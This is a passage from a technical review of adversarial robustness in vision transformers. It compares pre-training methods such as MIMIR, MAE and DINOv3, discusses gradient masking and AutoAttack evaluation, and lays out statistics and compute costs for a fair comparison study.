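MIMIR's ViT-S, pre-trained on CIFAR-10 itself, scored 53.18% under AutoAttack, but its six-point lead over DeiT-S seems to come from using 2 × 2 patches. With 4 × 4 patches, it scored 51.08% under PGD. If AutoAttack lowers that figure by 3.45 points, as it does with 2 × 2 patches, the result is 47.6%, almost the same as for DeiT-S. The two models also differ in labels, epochs and probably generated images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pre-training dataset.

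A result by Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, helps explain why the source of the images could matter so much. They construct problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate classifier is easy to learn, but learning a robust one takes an enormous number of examples. Each input has many large features, with values of +1 or −1, and one tiny feature. An arbitrary rule φ assigns a label to every combination of the large features, and the tiny feature has the same sign as the label:

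$$y=\phi(x_1,\dots,x_{d-1}),\qquad x_d=\delta\,y$$

A classifier that uses only the tiny feature is always right on unaltered inputs. An attacker can erase that feature with a change of size δ, so a robust classifier has to learn φ. With 50,000 examples, the construction uses 22 large features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, and the classifier can do no better than chance on the rest, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed about 50.6% on average.

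This limit applies to every learning algorithm, including one that first pre-trains on the same 50,000 inputs. More inputs would help even without labels, because the tiny feature reveals the label of each unaltered input. In this extreme case, pre-training can make a classifier more robust only if it uses new data.

Real photographs are less extreme, since neighbouring images tend to share a label. Prach and Lampert nevertheless found that more training data reliably raised robust accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR. They used networks designed to guarantee robustness to changes of limited overall size, and did not test ViTs or use AutoAttack.

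Jin and colleagues' second dataset, Imagenette, shows another way the source of the images can affect a result. It contains ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet. Their ViT-B scored 64.20% on it under AutoAttack, 16 points more than on CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes. Resolution may explain some of the difference, but the ViT-B had also already learned the ten Imagenette classes during its supervised pre-training on ImageNet.

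The gain from Jin and colleagues' method also varies with the dataset. For ViT-B it is 0.64 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.20 on Imagenette, and for DeiT-S it is 1.10 and 3.40. All their Imagenette accuracies are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests they tested on 500 images. Each accuracy would then have a sampling error of about two points, so the larger gains are less certain than they look.

### Data augmentation

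Data augmentation distorts training images so that the model sees more variety. Light augmentation usually means random crops and flips. Strong augmentation for ViTs often adds four methods:

- MixUp blends two images and their labels.
- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels.
- RandAugment applies randomly chosen changes, such as rotations and colour shifts.
- Random Erasing blanks out part of the image.

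Ordinary ViT training relies on strong augmentation because the model has few built-in assumptions about images. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) found in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* that such augmentation harms adversarial training. They trained a small XCiT, a variant of the ViT, on 100 ImageNet classes with all 16 combinations of four augmentation methods. Using none of them, or only Random Erasing, gave the most robust models, 3.84 points ahead of using all four, with no loss of natural accuracy. They suggest that the attacks already make the training images so hard to learn that further distortion does more harm than good.

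The finding held on the full ImageNet dataset, where Debenedetti and colleagues' complete recipe gained 13.1 points of robust accuracy over the usual one. Augmentation does not account for the whole gain, because the recipe also raises the attack bound gradually at the start of training and uses stronger weight decay. When they fine-tuned the resulting models on four smaller datasets, including CIFAR-10, the recipe still helped, but by at most 5.5 points, less than half the gain on ImageNet.

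Xu and colleagues tested augmentation on CIFAR-10 itself. With a normal fine-tuning schedule, a ViT-S reached its highest natural accuracy with only crops and flips. Increasing the strength of the augmentation gradually worked slightly better than using it in full from the start. This agrees with the ImageNet result. But the order reversed when they fine-tuned a ViT-B for 800 epochs:

| Augmentation | Natural accuracy | PGD-20 |
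|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 89.90 | 60.26 |
| With CutMix and MixUp | 91.01 | 60.62 |
| With CutMix, MixUp and RandAugment | 90.19 | 62.75 |

This is probably because strong augmentation slows learning but also delays overfitting, so it helps only in long training runs. The evidence is not conclusive, because the two experiments used different models and the first gives only natural accuracy. Still, whether light augmentation is better seems to depend more on training length than on the dataset.

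Strong augmentation may affect Xu and colleagues' comparisons on ImageNet, where they used CutMix, MixUp and RandAugment even for 100 epochs of fine-tuning. In such a short run, it may do the most harm to a model that starts from random weights, because that model has the most left to learn. Their ViT-S scored 31.40% under AutoAttack without pre-training and 37.22% with MIMIR pre-training. But their list of earlier results includes a DeiT-S trained with the light recipe that scored 37.90% after 110 epochs of adversarial training, also with a one-step attack, and no self-supervised pre-training. A better recipe can therefore add as much robust accuracy as MIMIR did in this test, although the MIMIR model's natural accuracy is 4.2 points higher than the DeiT-S's.

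### Studies at ImageNet scale

The main ImageNet studies of pre-training from 2023 and 2024 are mainly of historical interest, since later recipes changed both the data and the starting models. MIMIR has already been compared with the models of Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), which started from ordinary pre-training. Liu and colleagues tested two kinds of pre-training in a benchmark from the same year. According to Xu and colleagues' summary, pre-training with SimMIM, a masked-prediction method, on the larger ImageNet-21K gave about the same robustness as starting from random weights, and CLIP pre-training made some models worse.

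Liu and colleagues' SimMIM result is hard to reconcile with the 24-point gain from MAE on CIFAR-10. Training length may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues trained their main ViTs adversarially for 300 epochs on more than a million images, and a ViT may learn from such a long run most of what it would have learned from masked pre-training.

AdvXL (2024) took the opposite approach, training on web-scale image collections for a few very long epochs. The next table compares its ViT-B with others at 4/255.

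| Training before fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None listed (Liu and colleagues) | 300 epochs, 3 steps | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| Ordinary pre-training (Singh and colleagues) | 300 epochs, 2 steps | 74.10 | 50.30 |
| AdvXL | 20 epochs, 3 steps | 73.4 | 53.0 |
| MIMIR | 100 epochs, 3 steps | 75.68 | 52.96 |
| MIMIR | 300 epochs, 3 steps | 76.98 | 53.84 |
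| DINOv3 | 100 epochs, 3 steps | 73.75 | 51.62 |
| DINOv3, with 4 million generated images in fine-tuning | 100 epochs, 3 steps | 74.67 | 54.88 |

The AdvXL figure comes from PGD-20, so its accuracy under AutoAttack would probably be lower. The others come from AutoAttack.

After 100 epochs, MIMIR scores 1.3 points higher than the DINOv3 model without generated images, although MIMIR was pre-trained only on ImageNet and DINOv3 on a far larger collection. The two studies used different losses and optimisers, which could easily produce a gap of that size. Still, there is no sign that pre-training on far more ordinary images beats adversarial pre-training on ImageNet alone.

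Huang and colleagues also trained a ViT-B from random weights. It scored 48.06%, 6.82 points below the DINOv3 model they compare it with, which scored 54.88%. They do not specify whether they trained the model from random weights with generated images. If they did not, the fair comparison is with the DINOv3 model trained without them, which scored 51.62%, and the benefit of pre-training falls to 3.56 points.

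When Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model in their alignment method with DINOv3, MAE or CLIP, training collapsed within a few epochs, even with a much smaller λ. DINOv3 works well as a starting point for adversarial training but fails as a fixed target for the classifier's features. Huang and colleagues suspect that the features of these models change too much under attack because the models were not pre-trained on noisy images.

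### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It excludes defences that depend on randomness or optimisation at test time, which are difficult to attack properly. Its best results show what accuracy is achievable, but each reflects a whole training recipe. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet and hundreds of millions of generated images. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues' Swin-L reached 59.56%, about the same as the Swin-L pre-trained with MIMIR.

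Many leaderboard entries are also related. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models from the leaderboard in February 2025. Seven were Liu and colleagues' ConvNeXt and Swin networks or models built on those. Counting how many leading models use a certain kind of pre-training would therefore count some of the same training runs several times.

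The choice of test images can matter as much as the choice of pre-training method. Reznik and colleagues report 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack for the Swin-L on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. This appears to be the same network that scores 59.56% on RobustBench's 5,000. Liu and colleagues' ViT-B, at 49.7% in the last table, was also tested on those 1,000 photographs. If they are easier than RobustBench's, MIMIR's lead over the ViT-B is larger than the table shows.

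### Larger collections of ordinary images

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained on more images are harder to fool. They compared 36 released models, with training sets from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after an attack alters them, fell by 3.16 points on average with every tenfold increase in training images.

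But models trained on more images also tend to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues included both quantities in one formula, they got

$$\text{success rate}=137.67-0.46\log_{10}(\text{images})-12.53\log_{10}(\text{weights})$$

A tenfold increase in images now lowers the rate by only 0.46 points, compared with 12.53 points for a tenfold increase in weights. Going from ImageNet to the 142 million images of DINOv2 would lower it by about one point, rather than the 6.5 points given by the simpler estimate.

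Attacks succeeded less often on average against the self-supervised models (28.4%) than against the supervised ones (34.3%), but the two groups also differ in model size and training data. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%, even though some of the other models were trained on about 155 times as many images. Zimmerli and colleagues take this as a sign that careful selection of images matters more than their number.

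These results do not carry over to robust accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack. The study's "attacks" were colour shifts, overlaid patterns, added objects, blur, noise and changes of artistic style. They were unbounded and did not use the model's gradients. DINOv2 does very well on this test, but PGD with a bound of one colour level defeats its ViT-B almost completely.

### Which findings carry over

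Masked pre-training helps less on ImageNet than on datasets with smaller images. In Xu and colleagues' tests of ViT-S, MAE pre-training raised AutoAttack accuracy by 24.32 points on CIFAR-10 and by 4.24 points on ImageNet. Both gains are measured against end-to-end baselines that other training recipes have beaten by a wide margin.

MIMIR's lead over MAE holds up better. For ViT-S it was 2.69 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.58 on ImageNet, although the ImageNet test used only a one-step attack in fine-tuning. The direction is also the same when the models learn the final task from unaltered images. These are MIMIR's gains in natural accuracy over MAE, in points:

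| Model | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 0.00 | 1.14 | 1.24 |
| ConViT-S | 0.43 | 1.37 | 0.84 |
| ViT-B | 0.12 | 2.05 | 0.28 |

CIFAR-10 is a poor dataset for detecting such differences, because all these models already classify 95% to 97% of its images correctly.

Generated images help on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, 4 million of them added 3.26 points for ViT-B and 4.94 for ConvNeXt-B, less than the roughly eight points gained on CIFAR-10. But ImageNet had only about three generated images per real one, while the first million generated images for CIFAR-10 amounted to 20 per real one.

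Xu and colleagues and the *Guide* disagree on whether MAE or supervised pre-training works better, and the question is still unsettled. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which MAE also did worse than supervised pre-training after adversarial training, apparently because MAE relies more on fine detail that an attacker can change.

Tiny-ImageNet could show where between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet these effects change, but Xu and colleagues did not report the most useful comparison for it, an adversarially fine-tuned MAE. The effect of MIMIR's own changes on robust accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet is therefore unknown. The closest evidence is the 1.12-point gain from MIMIR's forerunner, which had no information penalty. Xu and colleagues also did not vary patch size on ImageNet, or compare light and strong augmentation over 300 epochs on that dataset.

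## Designing a fair comparison: attacks, repeated runs, tuning and cost

No study described so far compares several kinds of pre-training with matched budgets, a strong attack and repeated runs on all three datasets. Designing such a study starts with choosing the attack, because a weak one can distort every comparison.

### Why attacks miss

When an attack fails to find a harmful change to an input, robust accuracy counts that as a success for the model. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack and used it to retest 49 published models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for 48 of them, and for 13 the drop was more than ten points.

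One common cause is a vanishing gradient. A classifier gives each class i a score zᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities pᵢ. For an image of class y, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If the model is almost certain of the right answer, p_y is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term is nearly zero. The computer may round the result to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 has this effect without changing any of the model's answers. When harmful changes still exist but the gradients don't lead an attacker to them, researchers call it gradient masking. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traces one case to rounding in networks that were trained on voting data and often gave probabilities of exactly 1 and 0.

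Croce and Hein's tests include an extreme example, a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. APGD-CE, which follows the cross-entropy, lowered its accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%. The full AutoAttack lowered it to 40.22%. AutoAttack's targeted search uses a form of the following loss, which does not depend on the scale of the scores:

$$\text{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

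Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. If the right class scores 9 and the others score 6 and 3, the loss is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the loss at −0.5 but raises the probability of the right class from 0.95 to a value that rounds to 1.

Because masking affects some models more than others, a cross-entropy attack can rank them in the wrong order. These are Croce and Hein's results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for Madry and colleagues' adversarial training and for later defences by Carmon and colleagues, Pang and colleagues, and Zhang and Xu:

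| Defence | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 71.40 | 36.45 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 61.74 | 59.53 |
| Pang and colleagues | 57.07 | 43.48 |
| Madry and colleagues | 44.75 | 44.04 |

Zhang and Xu's defence goes from first place to last, and Madry and colleagues' from last to second.

The gap between PGD and AutoAttack results varies with the fine-tuning method, so no fixed correction can convert one into the other. Xu and colleagues used six methods to fine-tune ViT-S models pre-trained with MIMIR. The AutoAttack result was 3.45 points below the PGD result for standard adversarial training and 16.49 points below it for DBAT. DBAT scored 3.23 points higher than Generalist under PGD but 9.08 points lower under AutoAttack. A ranking should therefore use AutoAttack for every model or for none. Attacks that need less compute are still useful for tuning. Bartoldson and colleagues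 use PGD-40 with a loss based on score differences, which tends to give results about one point above AutoAttack.

Masking can also appear by chance. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) repeated TRADES training on CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart to CIFAR-10, and changed only the random seed.

| Run | Natural accuracy | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
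|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.63 | 24.41 | 24.26 | 20.27 |
| Masked | 55.93 | 28.72 | 12.15 | 10.42 |

The masked run appears 4.31 points more robust than the normal run under PGD-10, but its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is only about half the normal run's. Masking appeared in seven of ten runs with these settings, which include β = 3, compared with none at β = 6 and all ten at β = 1.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* uses β = 1. Its models may not have the problem, because Li and colleagues attribute it to the KL attack in ordinary TRADES training, and the *Guide* does not use that attack. But if its four test attacks alternate from image to image, as they seem to, only a quarter of the images are tested with Square Attack. Scored that way, the two runs in the table would reach about 22.8% and 17.4%, and the gap would shrink from 9.9 points to 5.4.

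Masking usually leaves signs. Without masking, the gradient-free Square Attack should succeed less often than PGD, but in the masked run it succeeded far more often. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) applied the same test to an older family of classifiers with a different gradient-free attack, and found masking in one type. Robust accuracy should also fall as the attack takes more steps or the bound grows. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) checks this for a ResNet-18 with up to 200 steps and bounds up to 64/255. Passing these tests does not rule out masking, and *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, found no single procedure that works for all kinds of defence.

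### When a defence needs its own attack

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), anyone proposing a defence must attempt one, but these attempts are often too weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose evaluations had already included adaptive attacks. They concluded that designing such attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs an attack fitted to it.

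*Keep It Real* (2025) used adaptive attacks to test defences that compress and restore an image before a ResNet or a ViT classifies it. The attacks revealed that one defence had been masking its gradients, and its accuracy collapsed. Another, which restored images more realistically, lost only a little accuracy.

Whether a study of pre-training needs an adaptive attack depends on what remains of the method at test time. A fine-tuned MAE is an ordinary ViT without masks or a decoder, so AutoAttack can compute gradients through all of it. Methods that keep an extra component, such as You and colleagues' noise removal or Lin and colleagues' attack detector, need an adaptive attack.

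MIMIR leaves nothing behind except the encoder's weights, but Xu and colleagues still ran two adaptive attacks. One adds MIMIR's information penalty to the loss that PGD maximises. The other ignores the classifier and moves the encoder's features as far as possible from those of the original image. Both take 100 steps. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, together with the ordinary results for the same models:

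| Model | PGD-100 | PGD with information term | Feature attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 56.34 | 56.31 | 78.41 | 53.18 |
| ViT-B | 57.87 | 57.85 | 80.49 | 54.55 |
| ConViT-S | 56.20 | 56.16 | 78.52 | 52.54 |

The information term lowers accuracy by at most 0.04 points. Xu and colleagues report a slightly larger effect because they compare it with PGD-20, but most of that difference comes from the additional steps. They also gave the term the same weight as in pre-training, 0.00001, which may be too small to change the direction of many steps. A determined attacker would try a range of weights. The feature attack is weak because features can move a long way without crossing into another class, so 78% accuracy under this attack is not evidence of robustness.

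Both attacks are weaker than AutoAttack, so they add almost no evidence. A better adaptive attack would combine a feature term with the DLR loss, with a tuned balance between the two. The model would then count as fooled on an image if either this attack or AutoAttack succeeded.

In the same test on ImageNet, a ViT-S with one-step fine-tuning scored 54.56% under PGD-20, which is puzzling because three runs of a ViT-S with one-step fine-tuning averaged 42.44% under PGD elsewhere in the paper. Xu and colleagues also cite a smooth loss surface as evidence against masking, but their plot shows how the loss changes with the model's weights, while masking depends on how it changes with the image. Separate results for Square Attack would be more informative.

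### Measuring robustness without an attack

*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* argues that robust accuracy covers only the attacks and bounds researchers choose in advance. It proposes a complementary measure, Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA), based on the idea that a robust model is sensitive to the visible structure of an image. SGA computes the loss gradient for a photograph once, extracts the edges from both the photograph and the gradient, and measures how well the two sets match. The model's score is the average over a few photographs, which need no labels and can come from an unrelated dataset.

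Across 38 models in four groups, SGA with ten photographs ranked 83.72% of pairs of models in the same order as PGD-50, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored 14 models in about 18 seconds, while AutoAttack took 5.4 hours for one large model on 1,000 images. Within groups of ViTs, agreement was 78% to 91%, compared with 98% to 100% for ResNets, ConvNeXts and Swin transformers. These figures are optimistic because they use the settings that worked best for each group, and some groups had only two models.

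SGA ranks models but doesn't measure the gap between them, and it reverses the order of about one pair in six. Two pre-training methods that differ by one or two points are probably among the harder pairs to rank. PGD-50 is a better substitute for AutoAttack, since the two agreed on the order of 88 of 91 pairs in the one group where the paper compared them. SGA could still help to choose which of many saved models to attack first, and the paper proposes it as a first stage of evaluation. The objection to fixed attacks is reasonable, but the evidence for SGA so far is its agreement with those attacks.

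### Sampling error and paired tests

A test set is a sample of the images that a model might meet. With n test images and a robust accuracy of p, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 5,000 images and an accuracy of 46%, the standard error is 0.70 points, so a 95% interval extends about 1.4 points either way. The attack adds very little uncertainty. *Improving Neural Network Robustness via Persistency of Excitation* (2021) found that repeated AutoAttack runs differed by about 0.01% or not at all.

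For a ViT-S with a convolutional stem on ImageNet, Xu and colleagues report 48.44% with MIMIR and list 48.08% for the earlier model. The 0.36-point gap amounts to 18 of the 5,000 images. If each model had been tested on its own random sample, the standard error of the gap would be 1.0 point and the 95% interval would run from −1.6 to 2.3 points, which is compatible with a clear lead for either model.

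The interval can be narrower because both models faced the same images. Many images are easy for both models or hard for both, and these do not affect the gap. Let b be the number of images that only the MIMIR model classifies correctly under attack, and c the number that only the other model does. The gap is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

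Here b − c is 18, so the uncertainty depends on how often the models disagree:

| Images on which the models disagree | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500, as for unrelated models | 1.00 | −1.60 to 2.32 |
| 500 | 0.45 | −0.52 to 1.24 |
| 250 | 0.32 | −0.26 to 0.98 |
| 84 | 0.18 | 0.00 to 0.72 |

Even with a paired test, the gap would be statistically significant only if the models disagreed on at most 84 images, or 1.7% of the total. Two differently trained networks almost certainly disagree on more, so the comparison is inconclusive.

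Pairing the two models' results on each image helps more when the gap in accuracy is larger. For the plain ViT-S, MIMIR's lead over the earlier model is 2.06 points, which is about twice the unpaired standard error and barely significant. If the models disagreed on 500 images, the same lead would be 4.6 times the paired standard error. The number of disagreements cannot be calculated from published accuracies, so researchers should release a list of the images each model classified correctly under attack.

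### Variation between training runs

A paired test can show that one trained network is more robust than another. It cannot show that the training method is better, because another random seed might give a different network. Xu and colleagues trained a ViT-S with MIMIR three times on each dataset and report these means and standard deviations:

| Dataset | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
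| CIFAR-10 | 87.92 ± 0.13 | 56.68 ± 0.039 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 63.61 ± 0.20 | 26.44 ± 0.05 |
| ImageNet-1K | 71.58 ± 0.14 | 42.44 ± 0.08 |

The paper does not specify whether the three runs repeated the 800 epochs of pre-training or only the fine-tuning. If they all started from the same pre-trained encoder, the figures leave out the variation from pre-training, which matters most for judging a pre-training method.

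The runs may have shared an encoder, because their results agree so closely. A standard deviation of 0.039 points is about four of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. If two runs disagree on D images and each disagreement is equally likely to favour either run, the standard deviation of one run is √(D/2) images. A standard deviation of four images would therefore imply only about 30 disagreements, whereas separately trained networks would probably disagree on hundreds. The close agreement could also be luck, because with three runs a measured standard deviation of 0.08 points is compatible with a true one anywhere from 0.04 to 0.50.

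The table covers only MIMIR, with PGD instead of AutoAttack and one-step fine-tuning on ImageNet, so it doesn't show how much results vary with MAE or end-to-end training. Li and colleagues' masked run shows that a new seed can occasionally change robust accuracy by ten points, a change that might easily not show up in three runs.

To separate the stages, researchers can pre-train P encoders and fine-tune each of them F times. The variance of the average result is then

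$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}^2}{P}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{fine}}^2}{PF}$$

where the two σ are the standard deviations due to each stage. Suppose they are 0.5 points for pre-training and 0.3 for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning one encoder six times gives a standard error of 0.51 points, while fine-tuning three encoders twice each gives 0.31. More fine-tuning runs cannot make up for having only one pre-trained encoder.

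### Fair tuning

Each method should receive equal tuning effort, measured either by the number of trials or, as in the *Guide*, by the computation used for tuning. In a study with a single ViT size, the two rules give the same result for fine-tuning because every trial takes about the same time. They differ for pre-training because an epoch of DINO takes more computation than an epoch of MAE. Equal computation is then the better rule, if the study also reports the number of trials.

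The number of adjustable settings also affects whether a comparison is fair. MIMIR has a penalty weight and a choice of two ways to estimate mutual information, and MAE has neither. The *Guide* avoided a similar imbalance between its losses by fixing β for TRADES, since classic adversarial training has no such setting.

Researchers should choose all settings on validation images separate from the test set. CIFAR-10 has no official validation set, so they have to set aside some of the training images. Xu and colleagues chose the penalty by comparing robust accuracies but don't describe a separate validation set. If they measured those accuracies on the test images, their choice partly fits the quirks of those images.

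Every method also needs the same early-stopping rule and the same number of checks. Robust accuracy on new images often peaks before adversarial training ends, so a method tested at its best epoch has an advantage over one tested at its last. Li and colleagues kept the version of each network with the highest validation accuracy under PGD-10. This rule favours networks with gradient masking, because masking raises PGD-10 accuracy. Adding Square Attack on a few hundred validation images would catch the worst cases.

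Dodge and colleagues proposed in 2019, in *Show Your Work*, that researchers report the expected best result as a function of the number of trials. Xu and colleagues' six penalty settings for ViT-T on CIFAR-10 illustrate the idea. If someone tried only some of the six, chosen at random, the best robust accuracy would on average be:

| Settings tried | Expected best accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45.91 |
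| 2 | 46.76 |
| 3 | 47.06 |
| 6 | 47.60 |

Adversarial MAE, without the penalty, scored 46.28% in a single trial, so MIMIR is slightly behind it on average after one trial and ahead after two. A curve for adversarial MAE, with the learning rate varied over the same number of trials, would show whether MIMIR still leads when both methods are tuned equally.

### A complete study

The following design compares five starting points for a ViT-S: random weights, supervised pre-training on clean images, MAE, adversarial MAE and DINO. All pre-training uses only the training images of the dataset the model will be tested on.

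The three pre-training budgets are the hours that adversarial MAE needs for 200, 400 and 800 epochs. Xu and colleagues do not give timings for supervised pre-training or DINO, but setting the budgets in hours makes it possible to estimate the total time without them. Each pre-trained model then gets 10 or 100 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning with PGD-10. A model that starts from random weights gets as many hours of adversarial training as the others spend on pre-training and fine-tuning combined. Every combination has three seeds, each with its own pre-training run.

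| Stage | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4 methods × 3 budgets × 3 datasets × 3 seeds | 108 |
| Fine-tuning | 108 encoders × 2 lengths | 216 |
| End-to-end training | 3 budgets × 2 lengths × 3 datasets × 3 seeds | 54 |

That makes 378 training runs and 270 finished models. The estimates below are based on Xu and colleagues' timings and are given in rounded hours on four A6000 graphics cards. The estimates for adversarial MAE use MIMIR's pre-training time, so they are slightly too high.

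| Dataset | Pre-training | Fine-tuning | End-to-end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86 | 164 | 84 | 334 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 187 | 337 | 177 | 701 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,286 | 2,477 | 1,262 | 5,024 |

The total is about 6,060 hours, or 252 days on one such machine, and ImageNet takes 83% of it. Tuning would add about 1,050 hours, with eight trials of 10 epochs and two of 100 for each starting point on each dataset. Testing adds less. Each ImageNet model might take three hours to test on 5,000 images with one H100 card, an estimate scaled down from the 5.4 hours that AutoAttack took on a network about nine times as large.

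Real projects usually need more computing time than such estimates suggest. The *Guide* used about seven years of graphics-card time, six of them on prototypes, additional experiments and early results. The design above needs nearly three years for the final training runs alone, although on newer cards.

If results vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3 points and each method is run with three seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between two methods is about ±0.7 points. That is narrow enough to detect a gap of 1.58 points, which is MIMIR's lead over MAE on ImageNet, but not one of 0.36 points.

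### A cheaper version

Researchers who mainly want to know whether the ranking changes can leave out the middle budget. They can use two seeds on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. On ImageNet, they can use one seed and reduce the attack steps in adversarial training from ten to three. If they keep the learning rate constant for most of pre-training, the short run can branch off from the long one. This version produces 100 finished models and takes about 1,140 hours, less than a fifth of the time for the full study. About 690 of those hours are for ImageNet.

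To test for a change, they compare the gap between two methods at one setting with the gap at another. Each comparison involves four averages, so with n seeds per average the standard error of the change is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{change}}=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With σ = 0.3 points, this is 0.42 points for two seeds and 0.60 for one. The version with fewer runs could miss a one-point shift but would easily detect a reversal like the one between CLIP and supervised pre-training, where a different fine-tuning schedule moved the average gap by 27.6 points. A change in the gap does not by itself establish a change of rank, which requires one method to lead clearly at one setting and trail clearly at the other.

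Five starting points give ten pairs to compare at every setting, and some pairs will seem to reverse order between settings by chance. Researchers can train new seeds for those pairs and judge the reversal on the new seeds alone. Including the original runs would exaggerate it, because researchers picked the pairs for their surprising results. If the order differs between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they should also repeat the CIFAR-10 fine-tuning with three attack steps, which takes little time, to check whether the number of steps explains the difference.

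### Which variables to match

The variables to match depend on the question:

| Question | Keep the same | Allow to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Does the objective help? | Pre-training images, ViT, budget, fine-tuning, tuning effort, attack | Only the objective |
| Does the whole recipe help? | Permitted data, total training and tuning budget, model size, attack | Objective, schedule, augmentation, loss |
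| Which released model should a practitioner use? | Target task, available fine-tuning and tuning time, speed in use, attack | Everything about the pre-training |

Comparing MIMIR with adversarial MAE under identical fine-tuning addresses the first question, although it would be useful to repeat the comparison with the protocol tuned separately for each method. MIMIR's comparison with the ImageNet models of Singh, Croce and Hein addresses the second question, but the total budgets differ. The *Guide* addresses the third question for small datasets.

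A paper that reports the following gives readers enough information to judge which of these questions it answers:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Objective, distinct images, images seen, update steps, hours and hardware |
| Fine-tuning | Loss, attack steps, bound schedule, epochs, augmentation, starting classifier |
| Attack | Bound, AutoAttack version, number of test images, any adaptive attack |
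| Checks for masking | Square Attack alone, PGD with more steps, PGD with larger bounds |
| Uncertainty | Correct or incorrect for every test image, seeds and standard deviation for each stage |
| Tuning | Settings searched, trials and hours per method, validation images, stopping rule |
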